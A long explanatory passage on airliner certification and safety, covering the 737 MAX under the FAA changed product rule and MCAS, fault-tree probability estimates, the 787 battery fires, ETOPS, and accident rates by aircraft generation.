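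1. The change, and every area of the aircraft that it affects, must normally meet the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies.
2. If the FAA finds that the change is not significant, the manufacturer may use older versions of those rules. The FAA has to consider the change together with earlier ones. A change always counts as significant if the aircraft loses its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold.
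3. Areas that the change does not affect may also keep older rules.
4. So may an affected area, if the FAA finds that a newer rule would add little to safety there or would be impractical.

The manufacturer cannot go back further than the rules already in the aircraft's certificate. For parts of the 737, that means 1967.

Under an earlier text, preserved in the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022), manufacturers could usually choose between the rules in the existing certificate and the current ones. The FAA restricted this choice in 2000, explaining in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* that manufacturers were bringing out fewer completely new designs and more products with several changes to old ones. In a 2013 notice of the same title, the FAA recalled that small changes had "accumulated into significant differences from the original product".

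The 2000 rule required manufacturers to show that the "changed product" complied. In December 2012 the FAA amended the rule to limit this to the change and the areas it affects, which it regarded as a clarification. The agency has also agreed its guidance with the European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities, according to its *CPR Outreach*, so a manufacturer faces much the same test from all four.

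### What the 737 kept

After the Ethiopian crash, the FAA asked an international team to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, led 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), is the main source on the approval. The FAA chose the subject and supplied much of the information, but the team often criticized the agency.

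The MAX had to meet rules dating from 1967 to 2012, and Boeing volunteered to meet a few newer ones. About 40 regulations had exceptions. The MAX also kept the basic avionics arrangement of the original 737. Its autopilot, autothrottle and flight management each have their own computer system, and these systems are only loosely connected.

One exception concerned the standard for warning the crew about faults. Boeing argued that new alerts would make the MAX differ from the previous 737 and might confuse pilots. This argument assumed that MAX pilots would already have flown the older version. But Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had gone straight to the MAX.

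A newer human-factors rule requires cockpit equipment, alone and in combination, to let trained pilots do their work safely. The MAX's certificate lists no exception to the rule, which suggests that the rule covered the whole aircraft. But Boeing and the FAA applied it only in part. Boeing did not identify MCAS as covered by the rule, and nobody designed human-factors tests for MCAS.

Boeing also relied on old assumptions about pilots. Guidance for test flights allows about one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

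0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the three-second figure back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The team found no study that supported it.

### Judging changes one at a time

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA followed the changed product rule correctly, and FAA staff never doubted that the MAX qualified as a derivative. The weakness was in what the rule required them to examine.

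The angle-of-attack sensors are the best example of this. Boeing had not changed them since the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect how they worked, so they counted as an unaffected area. But the sensors affected MCAS, because one false reading could now make it move the stabiliser. The team recommended that authorities also examine "areas affecting a change".

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of changes. If an update makes n changes to an aircraft with m unchanged systems, then

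pairs to consider = n × (n − 1) / 2 + n × m

A hypothetical aircraft with 20 changes and 100 unchanged systems has 20 changes to assess separately but 2,190 pairs to consider, 190 between two changes and 2,000 between a change and an unchanged system. The parts in most pairs don't affect each other, and nobody could test every pair. Engineers need a way to find the few combinations that matter, which may involve more than two parts. On the MAX, the dangerous combination included the sensor, MCAS, the disabled column safeguard and a crew distracted by other alarms.

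Boeing had an analysis meant to find combined failures, but for the angle-of-attack sensors it covered only the worst case, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already classed this case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. The analysis never separately covered false readings from just one sensor, a far more likely fault that MCAS had made much more dangerous.

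Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as novel either, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a version of it. The review team disagreed, because the two versions differed in important ways and MCAS used the stabiliser to change how heavy the control column felt, a purpose the regulations did not address. The team believed that FAA engineers who understood this would probably have demanded a formal paper, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators. The team made this judgement after two crashes, but it concerns a basic property of the tail that engineers could have checked without accident data.

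The rule's clause about invalid assumptions could in principle have helped, but it is of little use if nobody tests the assumptions. The team found that MCAS had invalidated Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond to a false angle of attack. Boeing had carried those assumptions over from earlier aircraft without formally validating them.

### One type rating for two versions

A type rating allows a pilot to fly a particular aircraft type, and several versions can share one. In the United States, the FAA's Flight Standardization Board decides whether a new version can share an existing rating. The manufacturer lists how the new version differs from a base aircraft and proposes the training, and the board evaluates the proposal.

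The FAA grades differences training from A to E. Level A is self-study, and level B adds taught material such as a computer course. Levels C and D require increasingly capable training devices. Level E requires a full simulator or the aircraft itself, and normally means a separate type rating.

Boeing wanted level B for pilots moving from the previous 737. Simulator sessions cost money and take pilots away from their normal flights, and an airline with hundreds of 737s has many pilots to train. If a short course is enough, the airline can put the same crews on both versions almost immediately. Boeing therefore had a commercial reason to keep both the differences and the training small.

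The FAA told Boeing that the combined effect of the system changes might require more than level B training. Boeing replied that no earlier derivative had faced such a requirement and that the FAA's guidance did not require considering cumulative effects. The FAA accepted these arguments on 26 January 2016, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Boeing was right about the guidance, but neither argument showed that pilots could manage the combined changes without more training.

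Around the same time, Boeing removed MCAS from the draft operating manual. No formal process required specialists in certification, operations and human factors to agree to this. The FAA approves a separate flight manual, but its guidance let Boeing put most procedures in the operating manual, which Boeing could change without FAA approval.

The board therefore did not fully understand MCAS, could not judge what pilots needed to know about it, and probably did not realise that anything was missing. Leaving MCAS out of the manual also removed a difference that the board might have wanted pilots to train for, though the review team made no finding that this was Boeing's motive.

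The board's evaluation flights were unlikely to expose the gap. An experienced airline captain sat on the left and an experienced test pilot on the right, and nobody assessed how well they worked as a crew. The team recommended using ordinary captains and first officers with a range of experience whenever the assessment takes place outside an aircraft.

### How much Boeing checked for the FAA

Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work, because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand a design best. At Boeing, the unit authorised to act for the FAA had about 1,500 staff, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The office covered five airliner families, with about two technical staff for each.

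The two units did different work, so the ratio of 1,500 to 45 does not by itself prove that oversight was too weak. The FAA's growing delegation is more troubling. It began by delegating the acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans and handed over more as the project went on, including safety documents related to MCAS that it had first kept.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA. Employees who had difficulty with a subject had to try to resolve it inside Boeing before involving the FAA's experts. They could contact the FAA directly to clarify a technical method, but then had to give their own organisation a summary of the conversation.

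More FAA engineers might not have been enough. Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but separate groups received the information in fragments, partly because the aircraft was certified as a derivative. Many of Boeing's documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so no single document described the whole function. The team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, but that seems right only if someone had first combined those fragments.

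The FAA has since returned a different power to Boeing, the power to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. From 29 September 2025, Boeing could do this for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency (FAA, 2025). Boeing resumed the work more fully on 20 July 2026, after a later FAA decision (FAA, 2026). Issuing these certificates would not reveal a fault in the design itself.

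### The case for derivatives

A completely new aircraft would not necessarily have been safer. The Comet combined jet engines, high cabin pressure and unfamiliar handling on take-off, and the last two contributed to fatal accidents within two years of its first passenger service. A derivative changes fewer things at once, and it keeps many parts that engineers already know the wear and failure patterns of.

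Airlines benefit too. The largest MAX, the MAX 10, shares much of its design with the others, so airlines can use related maintenance procedures, equipment and parts across their fleets (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries*, 2026). Boeing's argument about confusing pilots also had some basis, since Sarter and Woods's survey of 737-300 pilots found trouble with differing software versions.

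The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the changed product process effective for separate, well-defined changes. The certification of the MAX's fly-by-wire spoilers, panels on the wing that reduce lift, appeared to the team to meet all the related flight requirements. The team also had no objection to the certification for flight in icing. Hart added that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Many of those airliners were derivatives, but his figure does not separate them from new designs.

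So the argument is strong for parts that keep doing the same job, but much weaker when a part takes on a new one, as the angle-of-attack sensor did on the MAX. The larger 707 stabiliser that failed at Lusaka had also looked like a modest development of a well-tested part.

The drawbacks of keeping an old design also grow with time. Newer rules may be impractical to apply to it, and the exceptions accumulate even though each can be reasonable on its own. The review team found no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support the safety improvements in current rules, and it recommended that the FAA write some.

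### The 2020 act and the later MAX versions

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which added requirements for safety assessments and for evaluating human factors. On 20 October 2026, the MAX 10 became the first airliner certified under all of these requirements, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Boeing had introduced that version in 2017.

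Flight testing was only part of the reason certification took so long. By July 2026 Boeing had completed 98% of the certification flight tests, over 972 flights and about 2,060 hours. Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) described the main work remaining as "process rigor", which included reviews of how it had developed the systems and assessed their safety. The review team had found faults in the same kind of work on the MAX 8.

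The FAA had approved the smallest version, the MAX 7, on 3 August. By its own account, the agency performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts (FAA, 2026), which would be much closer oversight than it gave MCAS. It also required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the engine anti-ice system (Quartz, 2026). The anti-ice system could have overheated the engine inlets and weakened the structure around them.

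In 2022 Congress exempted the MAX 10 from an updated standard for cockpit alerts, according to Air Data News' *FAA to review Boeing 737 MAX 10 crew alerting system*. Congress instead tied the aircraft's approval to two improvements, which the Federal Register (2025) describes as a synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings.

Computers estimate a synthetic angle of attack from measurements other than the vane's. This estimate can help them judge which reading to trust when the two physical sensors disagree. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) says the new system makes false air data less likely and greatly simplifies the checklist for a failure. The switch would let pilots silence a false stall warning like the one on the Lion Air flight.

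These improvements address the two crashes more directly than a general standard for alerts would. But the exemption left a newer standard unmet, and the improvements will take years to reach the whole fleet. From October 2027, the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate for a new 737 MAX without them. Airlines can fly existing aircraft unmodified until October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash. The redesigned MCAS already protects those aircraft from a repeat of the original failure. Both deadlines apply to every version of the MAX.

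The MAX 7 and MAX 10 both received amended certificates, so they too are legally versions of the 1967 aircraft. The changed product rule has altered much less than the scrutiny around it. In 2019 the review team recommended that manufacturers also be required to examine unchanged parts that could affect a change, but on 17 August 2026 the eCFR text still required them to examine only the change and the areas it affects.

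## Estimating the risk of a design that has no accident record

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major" years before the 737 MAX carried passengers, so the rating was a forecast. Manufacturers make many such forecasts for a new airliner. For the worst failures, they have to claim a rate below about one per billion flight hours, which is too low for any flight-test programme to measure.

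### Consequences first, then probabilities

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one way to justify these forecasts, though manufacturers may propose another. In outline, engineers do the following:

1. They list the functions of each system and the ways each could fail, and grade every failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard.
2. They set a permitted probability for each grade.
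3. They work upwards from individual parts, asking how each could fail and what would happen next.
4. They work downwards from each serious failure, drawing a fault tree of the events that could cause it.
5. They support the assumptions and failure rates in the tree with tests and service data from similar parts.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
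| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough division. According to *AMJ25.1309*, an older guidance document, regulators looked at past accidents and decided that system failures in new designs should cause a serious accident at most once in ten million flight hours. Nobody could check that total without analysing every system on the aircraft together. The document therefore assumes, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that about 100 different failures could prevent a safe landing, and gives each an equal share:

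10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

If all the aircraft of one type fly 100 million hours in total, a failure at this limit has roughly a 10% chance of ever happening. That fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", a failure not expected during the whole service life of the type. But if the type has 100 possible failures at the limit, they would cause about ten accidents over those hours.

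The method applies to systems, such as a stall warning. It does not cover how the wing itself stalls, and separate rules cover structural strength. Even today, the method would not apply to the Comet's cabin or the One-Eleven's deep stall.

### A shared cause in a fault tree

In a fault tree, engineers multiply probabilities where several things must fail together and add them where any one of several causes is enough. Multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent.

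Take an aircraft with three pitot probes and suppose, as an invented figure, that each fails once in 1,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is

(10⁻³)³ = 10⁻⁹

which meets even the strictest target. Now suppose that one in every 100 probe failures comes from something that blocks all three probes at once, such as the ice crystals that Flight 447 met. The tree needs a second branch:

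(0.99 × 10⁻³)³ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁵

Because ice can block all three probes at once, losing all three is about 10,000 times more likely than if they failed independently. A fourth identical probe would hardly help, since the ice would block it too.

To prevent this mistake, the FAA counts a group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. But an engineer has to suspect a connection between the failures before asking anyone to disprove it. Sociologist John Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) similarly argues that regulators' reasoning about redundancy leads to imperfect predictions because the concept contains ambiguities that the calculation hides.

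Failures that nobody notices cause a different error, because they stay on the aircraft from one flight to the next. Suppose a backup valve fails silently once in 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. On an average flight, the chance that it has already failed is

10⁻⁵ × 1,000 / 2 = 0.005

If the main valve fails once in a million hours, the aircraft loses both valves at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, five times the limit for a catastrophic failure. With a check every 100 hours, the rate falls to half the limit.

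Until 2024, US rules allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure combined with one other failure could cause a catastrophe. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since 26 September of that year, requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of such combinations and to include the necessary checks in the mandatory part of the maintenance instructions. An advisory group recommended consistent criteria in 2010, and EASA adopted them in January 2020.

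The previous criteria dated from 1970, when an aircraft's systems were less integrated. Different rules then developed for flight controls, engines and other equipment, and a hazard could be covered by none of them. The FAA also expects the common standard to reduce the number of special conditions it has to write.

### How little a clean test record proves

A fault tree is only as good as the failure rates engineers put into it. For a new part, the evidence is often a test in which nothing failed. If the true rate is p per hour, the chance of completing n hours without a failure is e^(−pn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

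e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 hours without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one per 1,000 hours. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

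The MAX 10 had flown roughly 2,060 hours of certification flights by July 2026. If a particular failure never occurred in those flights, they could, on their own, rule out only rates above about one per 690 hours. Even the 28 million hours flown by the A330 and A340 up to the Qantas investigation could rule out only rates above about one per nine million hours for a failure that never occurred.

Engineers can partly avoid the problem for hardware by testing parts separately and combining the results in a fault tree. Software does not wear out, so its failures come from mistakes present from the start, and three copies of a program contain the same mistakes. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed that the testing needed to measure such software's reliability would take far too long. Models that extrapolate from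 the falling rate at which testers find errors did not solve the problem. Engineers also could not simply assume that versions written by separate teams would fail independently. Proving this would require measuring how often the versions failed together, which would again take an impractical amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, distinguished between achieving a very low failure rate and demonstrating it, and thought that demonstrating it was more often out of reach. Software may therefore be good enough without anyone being able to prove it. The A320 was an early case. The British Civil Aviation Authority certified the aircraft, but *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, the authority's head of avionics, as admitting that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

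Ashmore (2014) was more optimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard, though he thought quantification was unlikely to be practical in every case. His argument doesn't answer the objection to one-in-a-billion claims, but it is a good reason to measure more modest failure rates where possible. Separate versions of a program can also be worth having without a precise reliability figure, because Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that they bring some gain in reliability over a single version.

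Regulators deal with design mistakes mainly through what the FAA calls development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The FAA does not count these errors as failures, although they can cause failures. The gap in the A330's angle-of-attack filter was such an error, so a fault tree built from the failure rates of parts would not have revealed it.

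### The 787 battery

In 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries in the 787. One would be the main battery, and an identical one would start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity when the main engines are off. The FAA expected the 787 to be the first airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable batteries of this type and found its existing rules inadequate.

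The agency identified the right hazard four years before it certified the aircraft. It knew about fires and other problems with these batteries in phones and electric vehicles, and it knew that they were more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which heat from a failing cell drives further heating. In 2007 it issued special conditions with nine requirements, including that the design must prevent "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".

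On 7 January 2013, the auxiliary battery of a Japan Airlines 787 caught fire at a gate in Boston after the passengers and crew had left. One firefighter had minor injuries. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. In both batteries, cells had vented, meaning they burst open and released their contents. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing had predicted about one such event in ten million flight hours, but these two occurred when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000.

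At the predicted rate, the expected number of events in that time was

λ = 52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052

and the chance of at least two was

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) ≈ λ² / 2 ≈ 0.0000135

or about one in 74,000. If Boeing meant the figure for each of the aircraft's two batteries separately, the chance was still only about one in 19,000. The calculation treats the two events as independent. A manufacturing fault common to both batteries would make the pair less of a coincidence, but the prediction would then have left out a shared cause.

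The prediction was based on about 14,000 industrial cells that the battery's maker, GS Yuasa, had in service without a failure. This was a fairly large sample. A 787 battery has eight cells, so if the industrial cells had each run for two years, the 3/n rule would have given an upper bound of about one battery failure in ten million hours. But the prediction treated cells on the ground as equivalent to cells in an aircraft, which was doubtful. GS Yuasa thought that manufacturing and mechanical design affected the failure rate more than differences in chemistry did. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the electrical loads and surroundings of the two uses.

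Boeing also underestimated what one failing cell could do. In its analysis, Boeing treated overcharging as the only known cause of a battery fire, so the design included strong protection against it. To judge the effects of a short circuit inside a cell, Boeing relied on a single test from November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through a cell. The cell smoked, but its neighbours did not vent.

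The test used a preproduction battery at the mild temperature of the equipment bay in flight, not at its permitted maximum of 158°F (70°C). The battery case was also not electrically grounded, though it would be in the aircraft. After the incidents, American investigators repeated the test at 158°F, and the failure spread to every cell. Japanese investigators tested three batteries, and the failure spread only in the two with grounded cases. Like de Havilland's reused cabin section, the 2006 battery differed from those in service in ways that made the design look safer than it was.

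The special conditions should have exposed this gap. But no certification document linked each requirement to the relevant hazard, Boeing's assumptions and the tests meant to support them, and reviewers at Boeing and the FAA missed the problem. Writing a good rule for a novel feature had been easier than checking that the evidence showed compliance.

Before the 787 returned to service in 2013, Boeing improved the insulation between cells and put each battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside. The enclosure would contain a battery failure even if another estimate of its probability proved wrong. The NTSB asked the FAA to make sure manufacturers justified their assumptions about new technology and allowed extra margin where data were scarce. The FAA responded ten years later, in its 2024 guidance. There it also asks for clear documentation of pilots' response times, which Congress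 had demanded after the MAX accidents.

The 787 battery is a severe test of the method, but people know about it because the forecast failed. The Qantas pitch-down, by contrast, was within the permitted rate. We can't judge the accuracy of thousands of estimates from a few famous mistakes, but the battery case does show that a numerical forecast can pass several reviews while resting on one test and an unexamined comparison.

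### Downer's explanation for reliable airliners

In a paper on aviation and nuclear power, Downer argues that calculations of a new airframe's reliability cannot work in principle, even with better checking, and then tries to explain why they seem to work in practice.

Tests are informative only if they reproduce the service conditions that matter. Engineers choose those conditions based on what they already know, so the tests, and any calculations based on them, can miss an unknown failure mode. With the 787 battery, temperature and grounding turned out to matter. More tests can cover more conditions, but nobody can prove that they cover every condition that matters.

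Airliners are nevertheless extremely reliable. According to the publisher's summary of Downer's *Rational Accidents*, the usual account of their reliability hides the practices that produce it. *The Recursive Cycle for Ultra Reliability*, a reader's essay on the book by Li, describes these practices as repeated rounds of collecting faults from service, studying failures and refining the design. The lessons remain useful only if the next aircraft is similar enough. On this view, the forecast for a new airliner is accurate mostly because the airliner resembles its predecessors. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to build up the same kind of record.

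Several cases complicate this argument:

- **Tests do find unknown failure modes.** The One-Eleven's stall trials are an example. Airlines can also learn from service only if the aircraft is safe enough to stay in service, which the first Comet was not.
- **Slow change did not protect the 737 MAX or the 707-300.** Downer could reply that MCAS and the redesigned stabiliser had no service record of their own. But then the age of the basic design says little.
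- **Fly-by-wire was a sharp break.** Even so, fatal loss-of-control accidents became much rarer, as Airbus points out. This is the most awkward case for Downer, although it was service that established the result, since nobody could verify the software beforehand.

The first half of Downer's argument is hard to dispute, because the 3/n rule alone shows that testing can't practically demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. His explanation for why airliners are reliable is plausible but much harder to test. Every modern airliner has had both extensive analysis and long service, so we can't compare airliners that had only one with those that had both.

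Experience can also stop protecting passengers when the technology hasn't changed. In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* calls the event ominous because a simple, preventable manufacturing or maintenance error had endangered the flight. If reliability depends on habits built up over decades, a manufacturer that loses those habits can start building the same design less reliably.

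### Letting twin-engine aircraft fly further from airports

Regulators can also extend an aircraft's use in steps, so that less depends on an unproven forecast. In 1936 American authorities kept airliners within 100 miles of an airport, about an hour's flight with one engine stopped. From 1953 twin-engine aircraft had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, a limit based on the reliability of piston engines. Jet engines failed much less often, and the FAA began to make exceptions, known as ETOPS. The FAA allowed flights up to 120 minutes from an airport in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, if the aircraft and the airline met stricter requirements.

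Suppose an engine shuts down once in 50,000 hours. After one engine has stopped, the chance of losing the other before landing is approximately

shutdown rate × diversion time

The risk is one in 50,000 for a one-hour diversion and about one in 17,000 for a three-hour diversion. To keep the risk the same, engines must become three times as reliable before the permitted time triples.

Unlike one-in-a-billion failures, single-engine shutdowns happen often enough to count. If a hundred twin-engine aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, they accumulate 600,000 engine hours, and one would expect about 12 shutdowns. Most would end in a safe landing, so regulators could estimate the shutdown rate without waiting for an aircraft to lose both engines.

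The calculation still assumes that the engines fail independently. Contaminated fuel could stop both, and so could a mechanic who made the same mistake on each. This is one reason maintenance matters as much as the engine's record. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) covers design, operation and maintenance together. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal for that rule, also extended some of the requirements to aircraft with more than two engines, which can also have a fire or lose cabin pressure far from an airport.

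Regulators have sometimes accepted extra design work and testing in place of a service record. In 1995 they approved the Boeing 777 to fly routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, at single-engine speed, before it had carried paying passengers. This saved airlines a long wait, but even 1,000 test flights have only about a one-in-ten chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 flights.

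## What accident rates show when one generation of aircraft replaces another

Once an airliner carries passengers, its own accident rate can start to replace the forecast. Airbus publishes a widely used series of accident rates by aircraft generation, most recently in February 2026. The table gives its ten-year averages per million flights. A hull loss is an aircraft destroyed or too badly damaged to be worth repairing.

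| Generation | Last year plotted | Fatal accidents | Hull losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1981 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | about 2008 | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 2025 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Over their service lives, generation 4 aircraft have had 91% fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than generation 3 aircraft, and none in the last ten years.

The recent rates are based on few accidents. Airbus's totals imply that generation 4 made about 160 million flights from 2016 to 2025, so a rate of 0.04 per million flights means six or seven fatal accidents. Generation 3 had roughly 20 on somewhat fewer flights. If the two were equally safe, chance would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time.

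The figures support the claim that flying became much safer as the technology changed. They come from a manufacturer, which has an interest in a flattering count, but a study for the FAA and its Canadian counterpart also found a marked fall in the accident rate. That study covered 1,036 accidents to jets and turboprops between 1968 and 2007. It is harder to establish how much of the improvement came from the aircraft.

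### Who flies the older aircraft

Airbus plots a generation only while it makes more than a million flights a year, so the lines for the first two generations stop early. Comparing generation 1 with generation 4 therefore also means comparing 1981 with 2025. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture, as well as technology, for the improvement between those dates.

An aircraft generation's accident rate can change considerably while its basic technology stays the same, as happened with Generation 2. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2016* put Generation 2's lowest sustained rate at about 0.7 fatal accidents per million flights. The rate was 1.11 by about 2008 and 1.86 by 2016, although the 2016 figure is uncertain because the generation then made only 0.2 million flights a year. The aircraft had aged, but the airlines flying them had probably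 changed too.

Older airliners are more common in some regions than in others, so a high accident rate for an older type may partly reflect poorer training, maintenance or air traffic control where it flies. Allianz's *Global Aviation Safety Study*, produced with Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in 2014, divided airliners into a current group, in production since 1990, and an older group, in production between 1970 and 1990. The older group made up 53% of the fleet in Africa, compared with 25% in the Asia-Pacific region. Africa also had 45% of the world's aviation deaths in 2012.

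Safety also differs between airlines in the same country. *Airline Safety: The Last Decade*, a study of 1977 to 1986, put the risk of death on the established US domestic airlines at about one in 11 million per flight. It concluded that US jet travel would probably have become even safer without deregulation, because deregulation brought new jet airlines into the market.

The A320 family and the 737NG, the version of the 737 before the MAX, offer a fairer comparison. They are similar in size and often fly the same kinds of route, but only the A320 has fly-by-wire with envelope protection. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2021), each had 0.09 fatal hull losses per million departures through the end of 2020.

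If fly-by-wire alone had cut fatal accidents to a third, the A320 should have done better against the 737NG. The comparison is a little unfair to the A320, which entered service about ten years earlier, when flying was more dangerous in general. The counts are also small, 13 for the A320 and 10 for the 737NG, so a real difference of up to about a factor of two could go unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that much of the gap between generations 3 and 4 comes from other generation 3 aircraft and the airlines that fly them.

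Comparisons between generations also depend on how a manufacturer groups aircraft. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2002) put the A320 in the same "current" group as the MD-80 and the 737NG, and gave the first wide-body airliners, such as the 747 and DC-10, their own group. From 1992 to 2001, those wide-bodies had 5.3 accidents per million departures, almost twice the 2.8 of the older group that included the 727. Airbus puts most of both groups in generation 2, so its series cannot show this increase.

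### What the Airbus series leaves out

The series starts in 1958, so it misses the Comet break-ups. Airbus counts only flights carrying passengers, cargo or mail, so even a longer series would leave out the Comet that crashed at Karachi on its delivery flight and the One-Eleven lost in stall tests. These accidents exposed new failure modes, but no generation's accident rate includes them.

Each generation's line begins in its tenth year of service. For generation 4 that is 1997, so its first point combines the years from 1988 to 1997. The A320 accidents at Bangalore and Strasbourg happened when few of these aircraft were flying, so the accident rate at the time was higher than the average shows.

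Airbus counts the 737 MAX in generation 3. Moving the two MAX crashes to generation 4 would raise generation 4's rate from 0.04 to about 0.05 and lower generation 3's from 0.14 to about 0.13. Airbus's loss-of-control category leaves out accidents caused mainly by a system failure, so a crash that began with a faulty sensor could fall into another category.

In June 2025 a Boeing 787 lost engine thrust and crashed shortly after take-off, killing 260 people. Airbus left the crash out of its accident series because investigators had not yet established the cause. Waiting for a cause is reasonable, since the series excludes sabotage and suicide, but it had a large effect on the 2025 figures. The three fatal accidents Airbus counted that year killed 83 people, and all involved generation 3 aircraft. Including the 787, a generation 4 aircraft, would raise that generation's ten-year rate to between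 0.04 and 0.05, so its long-term advantage would remain.

Two of the three accidents that Airbus counted also had little obvious connection to the aircraft's generation. In one, a regional jet and a military helicopter collided. In the other, a cargo 747 left the runway while landing and killed two people in a ground vehicle.

### How the average can fall while a new danger appears

The accident rate of the whole fleet is an average weighted by traffic. If s is a group's share of all flights and r is its accident rate, then

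fleet rate = s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂ + s₃ × r₃ + …

In 2025 generation 3 made 41% of flights and generation 4 made 59%. With their ten-year rates, this gives

0.41 × 0.14 + 0.59 × 0.04 ≈ 0.08 fatal accidents per million flights

If generation 4's share grew to 75%, the fleet rate would fall to 0.065 without any aircraft becoming safer.

Now suppose airlines retire older aircraft while introducing a type with a serious design fault. The shares below and the new type's accident rate are invented.

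| Group | Fatal accidents per million flights | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 3 | 0.14 | 60% | 40% |
| Generation 4 | 0.04 | 40% | 59.8% |
| New type | 5 | 0% | 0.2% |
| **Whole fleet** | | **0.100** | **0.090** |

The fleet rate falls by a tenth, although the new type is 125 times as dangerous as generation 4. Passengers are safer on average, but those on the new type are in far more danger than before, which cannot be seen from the fleet rate alone.

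Nobody watching the fleet-wide accident rate would have noticed a problem with the MAX either. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958 / 2019* gives a rate of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights in 2018 and 0.11 in 2019. The rate fell in the year of the second MAX crash, when regulators grounded the type, though a single year's rate depends on only four or five accidents, so the fall means little in itself.

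### The first 280,000 flights of the 737 MAX

Boeing gives separate rates for each version of the 737, up to the end of 2020.

| Version | Fatal hull losses | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 53 | 0.91 |
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | 19 | 0.25 |
| 737NG | 10 | 0.09 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 7.12 |

Each version of the 737 was safer than the one before until the MAX. The MAX had two accidents, at a rate of 7.12 per million departures, which implies about 281,000 departures, almost all before the grounding in March 2019. This is consistent with Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2019), which gives one accident and a rate of 4.90 per million, implying about 204,000 departures by the end of 2018.

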